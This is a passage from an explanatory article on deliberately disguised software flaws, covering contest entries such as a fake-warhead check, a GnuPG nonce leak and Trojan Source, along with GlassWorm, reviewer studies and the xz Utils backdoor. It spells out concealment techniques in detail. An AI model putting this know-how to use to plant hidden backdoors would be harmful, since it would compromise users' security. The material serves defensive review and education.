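The header makes `float_t` another name for `double`, an eight-byte type for numbers with a fractional part. The main file includes this header. The file that compares the shapes uses `float_t` throughout but doesn't include the header. It still compiles because it includes the standard header `math.h`, which also defines `float_t`, usually as the four-byte type `float`. No file includes both headers, so the compiler doesn't detect the conflict. The main file passes a list of eight-byte numbers, and the other file reads them as four-byte numbers.

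Suppose the list has eight entries, which take up 64 bytes. The comparing file also reads eight entries, but at four bytes each, so it stops after 32 bytes and never reads the right-hand half of the scan.

It also misreads the left-hand half, turning each `double` into two numbers. The scans consist of whole-number counts, which need few digits, so the back half of each `double` is all zeros and reads as 0. The front half reads as a number with the right sign but a much smaller size. A `double` uses 11 bits to record its scale and a `float` uses only 8. Åkesson explains that losing those three bits has roughly the effect of taking an eighth root. By the standard number formats, 10 becomes 2.56, 100 becomes 3.39 and 1,000 becomes 4.48.

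Here are two invented lists, as they might look after smoothing, which can produce negative values:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, as stored | 1000 | −1000 | 100 | −100 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Fake, as stored | 10 | −10 | 100 | −100 | 1000 | 1000 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Genuine, as read | 4.48 | 0 | −4.48 | 0 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Fake, as read | 2.56 | 0 | −2.56 | 0 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |

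(On most processors the zero comes first in each pair, which makes no difference to the result.)

To compare two lists, the program multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the stored values, this gives 40,000 / (1,421 × 2,005), or about 0.01, so the program should reject the fake. For the values it actually reads, the result is 45.9 / (7.94 × 6.01), or 0.96, and the fake passes easily. In those values, the large peaks on the right have disappeared, and a left-hand peak that is a hundred times too small counts as more than half its proper size.

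To cheat, a country leaves a little fissile material in the fake, so that the peaks on the left are in the correct places, and adds another radioactive substance with strong peaks on the right. The added substance also lets the fake pass the first check, which is for total radiation. Åkesson had described that check in the documentation as protection against a country that removes most of the fissile material.

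Åkesson tested the method on 1,000 artificial materials, pairing each with a forgery made of 10% of the original and 90% of something random with a strong peak on the right. Many of these crude forgeries failed, but the host needs only one that works, and Åkesson's illustrated example matched at thresholds up to 0.72.

The documentation also described an honest-looking test in which the program told apart 1,000 pairs of different materials reasonably well. Randomly generated materials differ on the left as well as the right, so half a scan is usually enough to distinguish them. A tester could have exposed the flaw with two scans that differed only near the right-hand end, which the program would have treated as identical. But nobody would think to try that without some reason to suspect that the program ignored half its input.

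Craver noted that someone who misses the confusion over `float_t` will find nothing else suspicious in the program. To catch it, a reviewer has to notice that the line including `match.h` is missing and know that `float_t` is a standard name. A tool can detect the problem more easily. The gcc compiler has an optional warning, `-Wmissing-prototypes`, that flags any shared function a file defines without an earlier declaration, including the comparing function. A programmer who responded by including the header would then get an error about the two definitions. But the usual sets of warnings leave this one out, and many harmless programs trigger it.

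The flaw is deniable because forgetting to include a header is a beginner's mistake. The trick also depends on the machine. It fails on 32-bit x86 Linux, where `float_t` has a third size, so a reviewer who tested the program there would be examining a different fault.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, said in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms-control inspections, and no agreement on how to develop software that both sides could trust.

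### A patch that erases too much

Someone who knew C and number formats very well could find Åkesson's flaw. Other contests involved flaws in fields where such a person might still see nothing wrong. Entrants to the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which began in 2014, had to submit systems that look secure to experts but contain a backdoor, according to the rules that ianG (2014) passed on to a cryptography mailing list in *Underhanded Crypto*.

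A smaller edition, with five entries, took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2015. One task was to alter GnuPG, a widely used program for encrypting and signing messages, so that it leaked the user's private key. Hornby's *Second Underhanded Crypto Contest* describes the winning patch, by Joseph Birr-Pixton, which appears to make GnuPG safer.

GnuPG can sign messages with a method called DSA. For each signature it picks a secret random number, the nonce. If *H* is a number computed from the message, *x* the private key, *k* the nonce, and *r* and *s* the two numbers that make up the signature, then

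*s* = (*H* + *xr*) / *k*,

where all the arithmetic is done modulo a public number *q*. An attacker who learns *k* can rearrange this to *x* = (*sk* − *H*) / *r*. Everything on the right is then known, and the private key follows from a single signature. Partial knowledge is dangerous too. ImperialViolet (2013) noted that a leak of just a few bits of each nonce is enough, given enough signatures.

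The nonce must be smaller than *q*. GnuPG 1.4 picked a random number of the right length and, if it was too big, saved effort by replacing only the top 32 bits and trying again. The rest of the number was still random, so this did no harm. Birr-Pixton's patch erases the nonce from memory once the program has finished with it, which is standard good practice for secrets. It also erases the nonce here:

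```c
if( !(mpi_cmp( k, q ) < 0) ) {     /* check: k < q */
    memset(rndbuf, 0, nbytes);     /* added by the patch */
    continue;                      /* no */
}
```

The program wipes the rejected number before trying again, which looks tidy. But the next attempt reuses all the bits below the top 32, and the wipe has set these to zero. The new nonce therefore has at most 32 random bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker can try them all on rented computers, work out the private key each one implies, and check it against the public key.

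The leak happens only when GnuPG rejects its first choice of nonce. The frequency depends on *q*, and would be about half of all signatures for a value midway through its possible range. Ordinary testing does not reveal the leak because the signatures are valid. A C programmer can confirm that each added line does what it appears to do, but to find the flaw would also need to connect those lines with the shortcut elsewhere in the same function. Even then, only someone who knows how DSA fails would recognise that a predictable nonce reveals the key.

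Developers can also make signatures easier to test, rather than relying only on careful reading of the code. ImperialViolet points out that a program can compute the nonce from the message and the private key instead of choosing it at random. Signing the same message twice then gives the same signature, which a tester can compare with a known correct answer.

### Comments that vouch for the code

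The other winner at DEF CON, by Scott Arciszewski, pretended to fix a different weakness. A login page that answers faster for unknown usernames lets an attacker find out which accounts exist. Arciszewski made the program take equally long in both cases by checking the password for an unknown user against a random dummy. Crypto Village's *Underhanded Crypto Contest Results* reproduces the line:

```php
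// Returns false
return password_verify($password, $this->dummy_pw);
```

The comment is nearly always right. But the dummy comes from an insecure random number generator, and the site exposes some of the generator's other output in its web addresses. An attacker can use that output to predict the dummy and submit it as the password, which makes the line return true. In PHP, true counts as equal to 1, which is the administrator's user number in the demonstration program.

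Comments have no effect on what a program does, so its author can write anything in them. Several entries have one exactly where a reader might have stopped to think. Leurent labelled the deleted check "Extra sanity check", and Pease introduced the lines that overwrite the account as an audit report "to prove compliance". Åkesson's note about "desired precision" makes the crucial definition look like a considered choice. Nobody measured how many readers moved on because of such comments. A reviewer can at least treat each comment as a claim to test, for example by asking whether any input would stop `password_verify` from returning false.

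In 2015, Peter Jaric ran the JavaScript Misdirection Contest, which asked for elegant code that secretly sent a newly generated key to a remote server. Mann (2015), in *Spotting Malicious Code Hidden in Plain Sight*, described an entry that used the same trick as the 2003 kernel attack. A function is supposed to return a debugging message, a yes-or-no answer or the key itself, depending on whether `index` is 0, 1 or 2. It begins with `if (index = 2)`, which sets `index` to 2 instead of testing it. Because 2 counts as true, unlike the 0 stored in the kernel attack, the function always returns the key and never reaches the later checks. Mann thought many other entries were far more advanced.

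Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control money. Nick Johnson organised the first Underhanded Solidity Contest in 2017, on the theme of selling new digital tokens. The team that develops the language revived the contest in 2020 and received 16 qualifying entries (Heintel, 2020, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest*). That team could change the language, and Solidity (2024) lists finding design faults among the contest's aims, along with testing new features and restrictions.

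The 2022 winner, Tynan Richards, hid a flaw in a currency exchange using a little-known language quirk that Richards had studied for a university thesis, according to ChainSecurity's *Beware of Undefined Behavior!* (2022). Few auditors would have known about it. If the language's designers remove such a quirk, or make the compiler warn about it, auditors no longer need to know it. Neither change would help with a flaw like Birr-Pixton's, where the language behaves as it should.

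### Code displayed in a different order

In all these entries, the reviewer and the compiler receive the same text in the same order. In *Trojan Source* (2021), Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed how to make the code a reviewer sees differ from the code the compiler reads. Anderson had earlier co-written *Programming Satan's Computer*.

Computers store text in the order in which people read it. English runs from left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic from right to left, so Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters that control the direction of display. Most programming languages allow them inside comments and quoted text. An attacker can use them to rearrange a line on the screen. This is the display of a C program along the lines of one in the paper:

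```c
/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
    printf("You are an admin.\n");
/* end admins only */ }
```

And this is the order in which the compiler receives it, with the invisible characters left out:

```c
/* } if (isAdmin) begin admins only */
    printf("You are an admin.\n");
/* end admins only { */
```

The check is part of the comment, so the program treats everyone as an administrator. (The braces face the other way because Unicode mirrors them in right-to-left text.) Reading the displayed code carefully would not reveal this, but syntax colouring might, by showing the apparent `if` in the colour of a comment. Boucher and Anderson found that the method worked in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. They also described a simpler attack, which defines a second function whose name contains a non-Latin letter that looks like a Latin one.

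Rust's developers responded by making the compiler reject direction characters in comments and quoted text by default. They had searched every package version in the language's public registry and found such characters in only five packages, none of them malicious, so a strict rule would rarely inconvenience honest programmers. The developers of gcc added a warning to their compiler. GitHub began displaying a notice above affected files, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor began making the characters visible. Russ Cox, then the technical lead of Go, argued that the defence belonged in the tools that display code rather than in compilers, because the deception happens in the display. That seems right for reviewers, but a compiler that rejects the file also protects people who build the program without looking at the code.

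Invisible direction characters disguise code well until someone finds them, but they are then hard to explain away in a program written entirely in English. The obfuscated code described earlier is similarly hard to explain away once discovered, but its unreadability gives reviewers a warning that direction characters don't.

Criminals later used invisible characters more crudely, to store a whole program. In October 2025 the security company Koi Security reported GlassWorm, malicious code in extensions for Visual Studio Code that developers had installed from Open VSX, a public marketplace. The attackers used variation selectors, characters that normally choose between versions of the preceding symbol, such as a plain or a coloured emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, exactly enough to give each possible byte its own invisible character. In simplified form, the visible part of such an attack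 looks like this:

```javascript
eval(decode(""))
```

The quotation marks look empty but may contain thousands of invisible characters. The function `decode` turns these back into ordinary code, and `eval` runs it. GlassWorm stole developers' passwords and access keys, including those for publishing software, which let it spread to more extensions. In March 2026 another security company, Aikido, found the same technique in about 150 GitHub repositories.

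Warnings written for Trojan Source may not catch this, because variation selectors don't change the direction of text. But the attackers had to leave the decoder visible, and a programmer who knows JavaScript has good reason to question why a program would run what looks like an empty string. Someone who knows the disguise can find it without reading any code, by searching for the characters or by noticing that a file with only a few short visible lines takes up many thousands of bytes. Automated tools, including AI models, process the stored characters rather than an image of the page, so they may detect characters that a human reader can't see.

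## Measuring how well reviewers and tools find disguised code, 2013 to 2022

Wheeler found no existing count of how much of the contests' disguised code simple precautions would catch, and in 2020 published one for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The samples were vote-counting programs from the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest, which Wheeler had entered. One of the 41 published programs counted correctly, which left 40.

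Of the 40, nine misused macros and seven relied on lookalike characters, such as the letter `l` for the digit 1. Five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for them, two hid live code in what looked like a comment, and two used `=` for `==`. The other 15 fitted none of these groups. Many of the tricks imitated honest mistakes, so Wheeler thought that tools built to catch such mistakes might catch the tricks too.

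### Five simple countermeasures

Wheeler compiled every program using gcc with many optional warnings turned on, and counted a warning only if it pointed to the trick itself. Many of the programs also contained unrelated mistakes, such as printing a number in the wrong format. Wheeler ignored warnings about these because an author could fix them and leave the trick in place.

Two of the other countermeasures are rules for writing code. One allows a macro only where nothing else in C would do the job, and requires a name in capitals, parentheses around every parameter, and review by several people. The other bans names that a reader could mistake for a number or another name by confusing `l` with 1 or `O` with 0. Wheeler proposed countering disguised comments with an editor that colours comments and a tool that rearranges each file so that no code can follow a comment on the same line. Finally,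 AddressSanitizer monitors a running program and reports any use of memory outside the permitted areas, but it roughly halves the program's speed.

These are the numbers of programs that each measure caught, counted from Wheeler's program-by-program results:

| Countermeasure | How Wheeler assessed it | Programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| gcc warnings | Ran the compiler on every program | 15 |
| Limits on macros | Judged from the code | 9 |
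| Ban on confusable names | Judged whether a tool could find them | 8 |
| AddressSanitizer | Partly inferred from how the tool works | 5 |
| Colouring and rearranging comments | Judged from the code | 2 |

Some programs appear in more than one row. Altogether, at least one measure caught 30 of the 40.

Matthew Eastman's program is one of two that only AddressSanitizer would catch. It contains this line:

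```c
givenTime--;
```

`givenTime` holds the address of a time, so the line moves to the preceding item in memory, where the program keeps its votes, though it seems to move a time back by one second. A later line then overwrites the data there. The code compiles because the types are all valid, and Wheeler thought the comments did a good job of making both lines look reasonable.

### The ten that got through

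A defect in gcc accounts for one of the ten. Kristian Nielsen's program has a loop that seems only to skip blanks. The code that counts Kerry's votes follows at the same indentation, so it looks separate. It is actually part of the loop, so it runs only when the program has just read a blank, which is never a vote for Kerry. Wheeler had switched on gcc's warning about misleading indentation, but it did not appear, and he reported the defect to the warning's developer. A tool that reformats the whole file, which Wheeler also recommended, should expose the trick by indenting the code correctly.

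Wheeler judged that six of the other nine would make a reviewer suspicious anyway. One uses an unreadable build script. Another, which Wheeler had written for the contest, repeats a lot of code because it includes a second copy of the counting code for election day.

That leaves three programs that got past both the countermeasures and Wheeler's sense of what looks odd. Jared Sohn's checks for a Nader vote like this:

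```c
((Vote == 'n') || (Vote == 'n'))
```

One of the letters should be a capital. Without it, the program counts every `N`, the contest's symbol for Nader, under "Other".

Robert Seace's program passes its vote totals to a function that begins as follows:

```c
uchar vote = arg1, *totals = arg2;
```

Each total is a whole number several bytes long, but `uchar` means a single byte, so the function alters individual bytes inside the totals. The compiler warned only about the part of this line before the comma.

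Matthew Russotto's program keeps a table, `Tallymap`, of which candidate each character stands for. A loop is supposed to set every entry to "Other" before the program fills in the candidates' letters, but it takes its length from a much smaller table, `Tally`, so it stops early.

Wheeler suggested an extra compiler warning or a stricter review rule for each of these. All three programs also cheat regardless of the date, so a good test could expose them without anyone reading the code. The contest's judges had given them only 3.7, 4.3 and 5.3 out of ten, well below the winners, so a low mark did not mean that tools could easily find the trick.

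### How much the result proves

The figure of 30 out of 40 is less reliable than it looks. Wheeler did not have time to run AddressSanitizer on every program, and without it the total falls to 28. The tool also reports an overrun only if one happens during the test, so for a program that miscounts on one day of the year, the tester may have to set the clock to that day. No tool enforced the ban on confusable names. One of the 30 programs, by Kenneth Davis, did not miscount when Wheeler tried it. The only measure he ran on every program, gcc, caught 15.

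All the samples were malicious, so the study does not measure how often harmless code is reported as malicious (the false positive rate). That rate matters for rules of this kind. Wheeler cites Les Hatton, who applied a well-known set of C coding rules to real programs and found the proportion of real faults among the violations "unacceptably low".

Wheeler also picked the countermeasures after studying the tricks, and acknowledged that someone might call this unfair. He replied that he only wanted to demonstrate that a few simple, general measures can often detect underhanded code. The results support that, but they don't show what share of new underhanded code the same measures would catch, particularly if its author knew about them.

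The entrants of 2004 had no reason to evade these measures. Neither of the two who used `=` for `==` added the extra parentheses that silence gcc's warning, although the kernel attacker had done so a year earlier. Later contest winners would have fared better against them. Wheeler did not switch on the gcc warning that exposes Linus Åkesson's fake-warhead program. Sam Blackburn's luggage program deleted its records through an overrun from one field of a record into the next, which AddressSanitizer normally misses. Wheeler said that the winning entries in the cryptography contests, which exploited weaknesses in the cryptographic method instead of the programming language, needed review by cryptography specialists.

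He argued that the measures don't need to be perfect, because an attacker has to write code that does a particular wrong thing while appearing correct, and each additional check makes that harder. He recommended publishing some countermeasures and keeping the details of others private to stop attackers from adapting. This might help an organisation that reviews code privately, but an open-source project that tests every change in public would find it harder to keep those details secret.

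The study also lists broader precautions that Wheeler did not test. One is to allow only ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols, in source files. This would have blocked the invisible direction characters used in Trojan Source, an attack made public the following year. A looser rule that permits other characters in comments would not have blocked the attack, because comments are one of the places where Trojan Source puts direction characters. Wheeler (2021) drew attention to the study on a security mailing list in November 2021.

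### Attackers who had read the defence

An earlier experiment did let the attackers adapt. Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*, built a checker for Android apps and gave its source code and design documents to five separately funded corporate teams. The teams then wrote Trojans, apps with hidden malicious behaviour, to defeat it. The researchers analysed 72 apps, 57 of them Trojans.

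The checker requires the app's developer to declare where sensitive information may go. For a simple sound recorder, the declaration might be a single line that lets audio from the microphone go to the phone's storage. The developer also labels the data in the source code with its origin and permitted destinations, like this:

```java
@Source(RECORD_AUDIO) @Sink(FILESYSTEM)
```

Suppose the developer wants the recorder to send audio secretly to a server. A command that sends data over the internet accepts only data whose label permits it, so the checker reports an error. If the developer adds `INTERNET` to the label, the label no longer matches the declaration, and the checker rejects the app. If the developer also adds `INTERNET` to the declaration, the app passes the checker, but a human auditor at the app store still reads the declaration. Declarations averaged six lines in the experiments,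 and the auditor can ask why a sound recorder needs to send audio over the internet.

The checker detected 82% of the Trojans, and 96% of those whose harm involved sending information where it should not go. These are strong results against skilled people who had studied the tool. The developer had to add about six labels per 100 lines of code, and the auditor spent about half an hour per 1,000 lines, or about four hours for an app of average length in the study. The store also has to see the source code.

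One strength of this method is that nobody has to judge intent. An undeclared flow of information is grounds for rejecting the app whether it is a bug or sabotage, so the author gains nothing by making sabotage look like a bug. The auditor needs to know what the app is for, but does not need to recognise any particular disguise. Ernst and colleagues did not claim to cover every kind of harm, and their checker does not cover attacks such as phishing or draining the battery. It would also be of little use against the programs that Wheeler studied. For example, a vote counter that gives Kerry's votes to Bush reads the same information as an accurate one and prints its totals in the same place.

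### What Wheeler noticed about people

Wheeler tried to find the malicious lines in each program with the help of the contest's own notes, but the notes for four of them were wrong, misleading or incomplete. The notes for the program described earlier gave a letter O as the cause of an arithmetic fault. The notes for Travis Fisher's program left out the attack, which was in the command used to compile the program rather than in the source file. Geir Thomassen's program, the one that counted correctly, did not contain the trick described in its notes. The phrase "gets instead of equals" in the notes for Brad Grzesiak's program sounds like a reference to the C function `gets`, but the program uses `=` in place of `==`.

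These errors are only modest evidence that disguised code is hard to explain. Only the error about the O is clearly a misdiagnosis. The others may have come from a lost command, a mix-up of files and careless wording.

Wheeler also found the tricks easier to spot with practice, and suggested that training on samples might greatly improve a reviewer's chances. This is one person's impression. He pointed out that the samples ran roughly from hardest to easiest, but he believed that practice had helped as well.

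### Flaws in plain view

Controlled experiments on reviewers have mostly used flaws that nobody tried to disguise. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted a vulnerability in the code, but at first they told participants only that the study was about code review.

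Eighty of the participants received a version with an SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command. The code looked up an employee along these lines:

```java
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

Entering `x' OR '1'='1` as an employee number makes the condition true for every employee. The other 66 participants received a version that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from trusting user input, and their remedies are similar.

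In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity. The researchers then told everyone the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked quantity. In total, 60 people missed the flaw both times, although it was in plain view.

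The gap between the two versions suggests that many reviewers were recognising a familiar pattern rather than working out what a hostile user could do. Participants who found the SQL injection often said it was common or that they had seen it before, while those who found the other flaw more often mentioned habitually checking every input. An underhanded author can avoid familiar patterns, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

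The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check that participants were making an effort, and about half the participants found it. In eight of the explanations for missing the unchecked quantity, participants said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. An attacker could exploit this confusion by leaving a small, harmless mistake for a reviewer to find.

### The effect of being told to look

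Participants in the 2021 experiment who heard the warning also read the code a second time, which may have helped by itself. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 new participants to four groups and having each participant review the code once. The code registered users for a website and contained two planted flaws. It copied the user's personal details into a log file if the database reported an error, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that lets an attacker test guesses very quickly.

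| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the leak into the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist chosen for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Braz and colleagues reported that reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, and the proportions are easier to interpret. The share of reviewers who noticed MD5 roughly tripled, from 21% to 61%, and the share who noticed the leak rose from 3% to 46%.

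The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one, which included items relevant to both flaws. Many of those who still missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws before reading the checklist. The only participant who noticed the leak without being told to look for security problems worked at a bank that warns its staff about this sort of logging.

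These results are directly relevant to underhanded code because reviewers rarely have a reason to suspect an author. One participant who had received no special instructions explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." By contrast, the developer who diagnosed the planted kernel lines in 2003 already knew that an intruder might have written them.

Telling all reviewers to be suspicious may lead them to report more vulnerabilities that aren't real. Neither experiment measured this, since every version of the code contained a vulnerability. In an earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite as a sign that manual security review is not very effective, thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of common types. None of them found all seven, and more experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate.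 The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

In both of Braz's experiments, volunteers read an invented program, and most people who opened the study's web page did not finish the study. Reviewers who know a project well might do better, or they might trust a colleague too readily.

### Planted flaws sent to the Linux kernel

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota studied what they called hypocrite commits, small changes that fix a minor fault but create a serious one. The serious flaw comes from how the change interacts with code elsewhere, so it can look like an improvement to anyone who reads only the change. The researchers emailed three such patches to Linux kernel maintainers who were doing their normal work, and concluded that a malicious contributor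 could plausibly get flaws into the kernel this way.

The maintainers had not been told about the experiment. When a 2021 security conference accepted the paper, a group of security professionals and academics objected in a letter to the conference's chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the researchers had experimented on the developers as human subjects. The researchers responded in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that the faulty patches had never left the email exchanges, so no Linux user was at risk, and that they had tried to take up as little of the maintainers' time as possible. This answers the concern about users' safety, but not the objection that the maintainers had no say in whether to take part. The researchers withdrew the paper in April 2021.

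Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, pointed out that three patches are too few for meaningful statistical analysis. A reviewer who normally catches half of all such patches would miss three in a row one time in eight. Jones also suspected that the researchers had picked whatever cases were convenient.

A larger part of the paper concerns accidental vulnerabilities. Wu and Lu collected 138 known kernel vulnerabilities that small, well-meant patches had introduced. In one case, a single added line appeared to correct error handling but made the kernel use memory after releasing it, and the flaw remained for five years. Wu and Lu considered some of the vulnerabilities in the kernel's history quite obvious and blamed carelessness, but they attributed most of those they analysed to the complexity of the code.

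The 138 cases are good evidence that a small, reasonable-looking patch can introduce a serious flaw without the kernel's reviewers noticing. A malicious contributor could also claim that a planted flaw was a mistake, because it would resemble many honest ones. But all the cases had already passed review, so they can't show how many similar flaws the maintainers stopped.

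## 2021 to March 2024: how the xz Utils backdoor was hidden

The attacker who planted a backdoor in xz Utils, using the name "Jia Tan", first became one of its maintainers, whereas Wu and Lu sent their faulty patches to maintainers who could reject them. xz Utils consists of the command `xz`, which compresses files, and the library liblzma, which lets other programs do the same. Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils in his spare time since 2009.

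### A helpful newcomer

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox reconstructed the takeover from public emails and commits. Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. More patches followed, which Cox considers harmless even in retrospect. Collin first accepted a patch from Tan in February 2022.

In April 2022, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin had still not accepted one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had accepted four others. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could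 do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

The email addresses of the two complainers, Kumar and Ens, have not been found anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, lists Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan as three identities that pressed Collin to give up the project. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found similar patterns of activity among several accounts but no direct link between them. The evidence connecting the complainers to Jia Tan is circumstantial, but both demanded what Jia Tan needed.

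By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly. On 18 March 2023 Jia Tan marked version 5.4.2 as ready, which Cox counts as Jia Tan's first release. Collin later published a review of every commit from this period on the website of Tukaani, the project that produces xz. He noted there that he had still built and signed the 5.4.2 tarball himself. The backdoor would depend on Jia Tan building the tarballs, which began with version 5.4.3.

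Przymus and Durieux counted only eight malicious commits in Jia Tan's 2.6 years on the project, all of them in 2024. They classified every line that Jia Tan had changed and found that most were documentation and translations. Such work builds a long record of contributions without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also did a reasonable job of answering users' questions, announcing releases and reviewing other people's code.

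Collin read Jia Tan's code, and their working relationship was ordinary, as were Jia Tan's mistakes. In his review, Collin mentions fixing a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reverting a change he disliked, and accepting others only because Jia Tan kept insisting.

Collin even questioned one release, version 5.4.5, because its tarball recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. Jia Tan had most likely used the wrong command to create it, but wouldn't admit to such a simple error. Collin compared the contents with a copy he had built himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead.

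### Test files with no source to read

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added two compressed files containing most of the backdoor to a directory of test data, where reading the C code would not reveal it. A compression library needs such files, including damaged ones, to test how it handles bad input. According to a note in the directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the files had been made by hand, byte by byte, so there was no better "source code" than the files themselves. A reviewer who opened one of the new files would therefore have had no reason to find meaningless bytes suspicious.

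One of the new files, `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`, was accurately described as having three parts, with corrupt data in the middle one. But the damage was reversible. The attacker had swapped tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores throughout the compressed data. Swapping them back produced a valid file containing a short shell script, a list of commands for the operating system.

The other file, `good-large_compressed.lzma`, decompressed without errors into a mixture of junk and useful data. The short script skipped 1,024 bytes, kept the next 2,048, and repeated this 16 times before keeping a final piece. In version 5.6.1 that piece was 939 bytes long, bringing the total kept to 33,707 bytes. These bytes held a second, much longer script and the compiled backdoor, each scrambled with a different cipher. The scripts unpacked all this using only standard tools, including `xz` itself.

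According to Collin's review, the project's test script tries to decompress every file in the directory, including these two. Freund had mistakenly thought that version 5.6.0 did not use them for any tests. The files therefore worked as test files, and a developer who ran the tests would have seen nothing unusual. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) describes them as harmless without the code that triggered them, which was never in the repository.

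### A build file that looked right at a glance

That code was in the release tarball, in a file named `build-to-host.m4`. Files ending in `.m4` help GNU autoconf produce `configure`, the script that inspects a machine before the build. xz normally includes several of them only in its tarballs, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself. The attacker made this one by altering a copy of a harmless file with the same name, from a collection that many GNU projects share.

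Since 15 February, the repository had contained an instruction to ignore any file of this name. According to Collin, even this was technically correct, because the tools that prepare a release generate the standard version of the file.

The attacker raised the file's version number from 3 to 30 and updated its copyright year. In *The xz attack shell script*, Cox called the alterations "a fairly plausible set of diffs, in case anyone thought to check". They looked much like the cryptic code around them, but Cox found that several details made no sense when read closely. The last two details in this table are from the Makefile, the list of compilation steps that `configure` writes and the attacker's script then edited.

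| What the reader sees | What it appears to be | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A comment about finding settings from Automake, another build tool | An explanation of the next line | A cover for a search through every file in the package, which finds only the corrupt test file |
| `sed "r\n"` | Something to do with line endings | A command that passes the data on unchanged |
| A variable with `prefix` in its name | The start of a file name | The end of one, `xz`, which is also the name of the program that will decompress the file |
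| A variable named `gl_path_map` | A conversion of file paths | The exchange of characters that repairs the corrupt file |
| `am__test_dir` | A directory | A single file |
| `sed rpath` | Part of `-rpath`, a common option for another tool | Another command that passes the data on unchanged |

The altered file also sets a value called `HAVE_PKG_CONFIGMAKE`, which makes the search look like a routine build check. Someone who replied to Freund's report on the mailing list looked for other uses of that value and found none.

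Obfuscated code is usually easy to spot because it is hard to read, but here the legitimate code was hard to read too. To recognize the malicious code, a reviewer had to know the shell's tools well enough to notice that `r` makes `sed` read a file, and be patient enough to work out what each variable would contain. A reviewer who knew where the file containing this code should have come from could instead have compared it with the standard copy.

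### A script that ran only in certain builds

When `configure` finished, the altered file unpacked and ran the short script, which unpacked and ran the long one. The long script continued only on 64-bit Intel-type (x86-64) Linux, with the gcc compiler and the GNU linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into a program or library. It also checked for signs that the build was producing a package for a Debian-style or Red Hat-style distribution. If any check failed, it stopped without a message.

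Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A programmer who downloaded the tarball and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library.

If every check passed, the script added lines to the Makefile, scattered so that nobody would see them together. These lines made the script run again while the library was being compiled. This time it extracted the backdoor as an object file, a piece of compiled code ready for linking. It then took the text of one of xz's genuine source files, `crc64_fast.c`, changed a few lines, and sent the result straight to the compiler along with the object file.

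The script never saved the changed code to a file, so anyone who looked at the source after the build would have found it intact. The script also told the compiler to record the original file's name for debugging, and it deleted its working files afterwards. The backdoor's object file had nearly the same name as the genuine one, with a hyphen in place of an underscore (`crc64-fast` instead of `crc64_fast`).

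Jonathan Schleifer extracted the object file from version 5.6.1 and described it in a reply to Freund. He found that it was 88 kilobytes, which seemed large for a backdoor in a login program. Its functions had the names of real liblzma functions but did something entirely different.

### From a compression library to the login server

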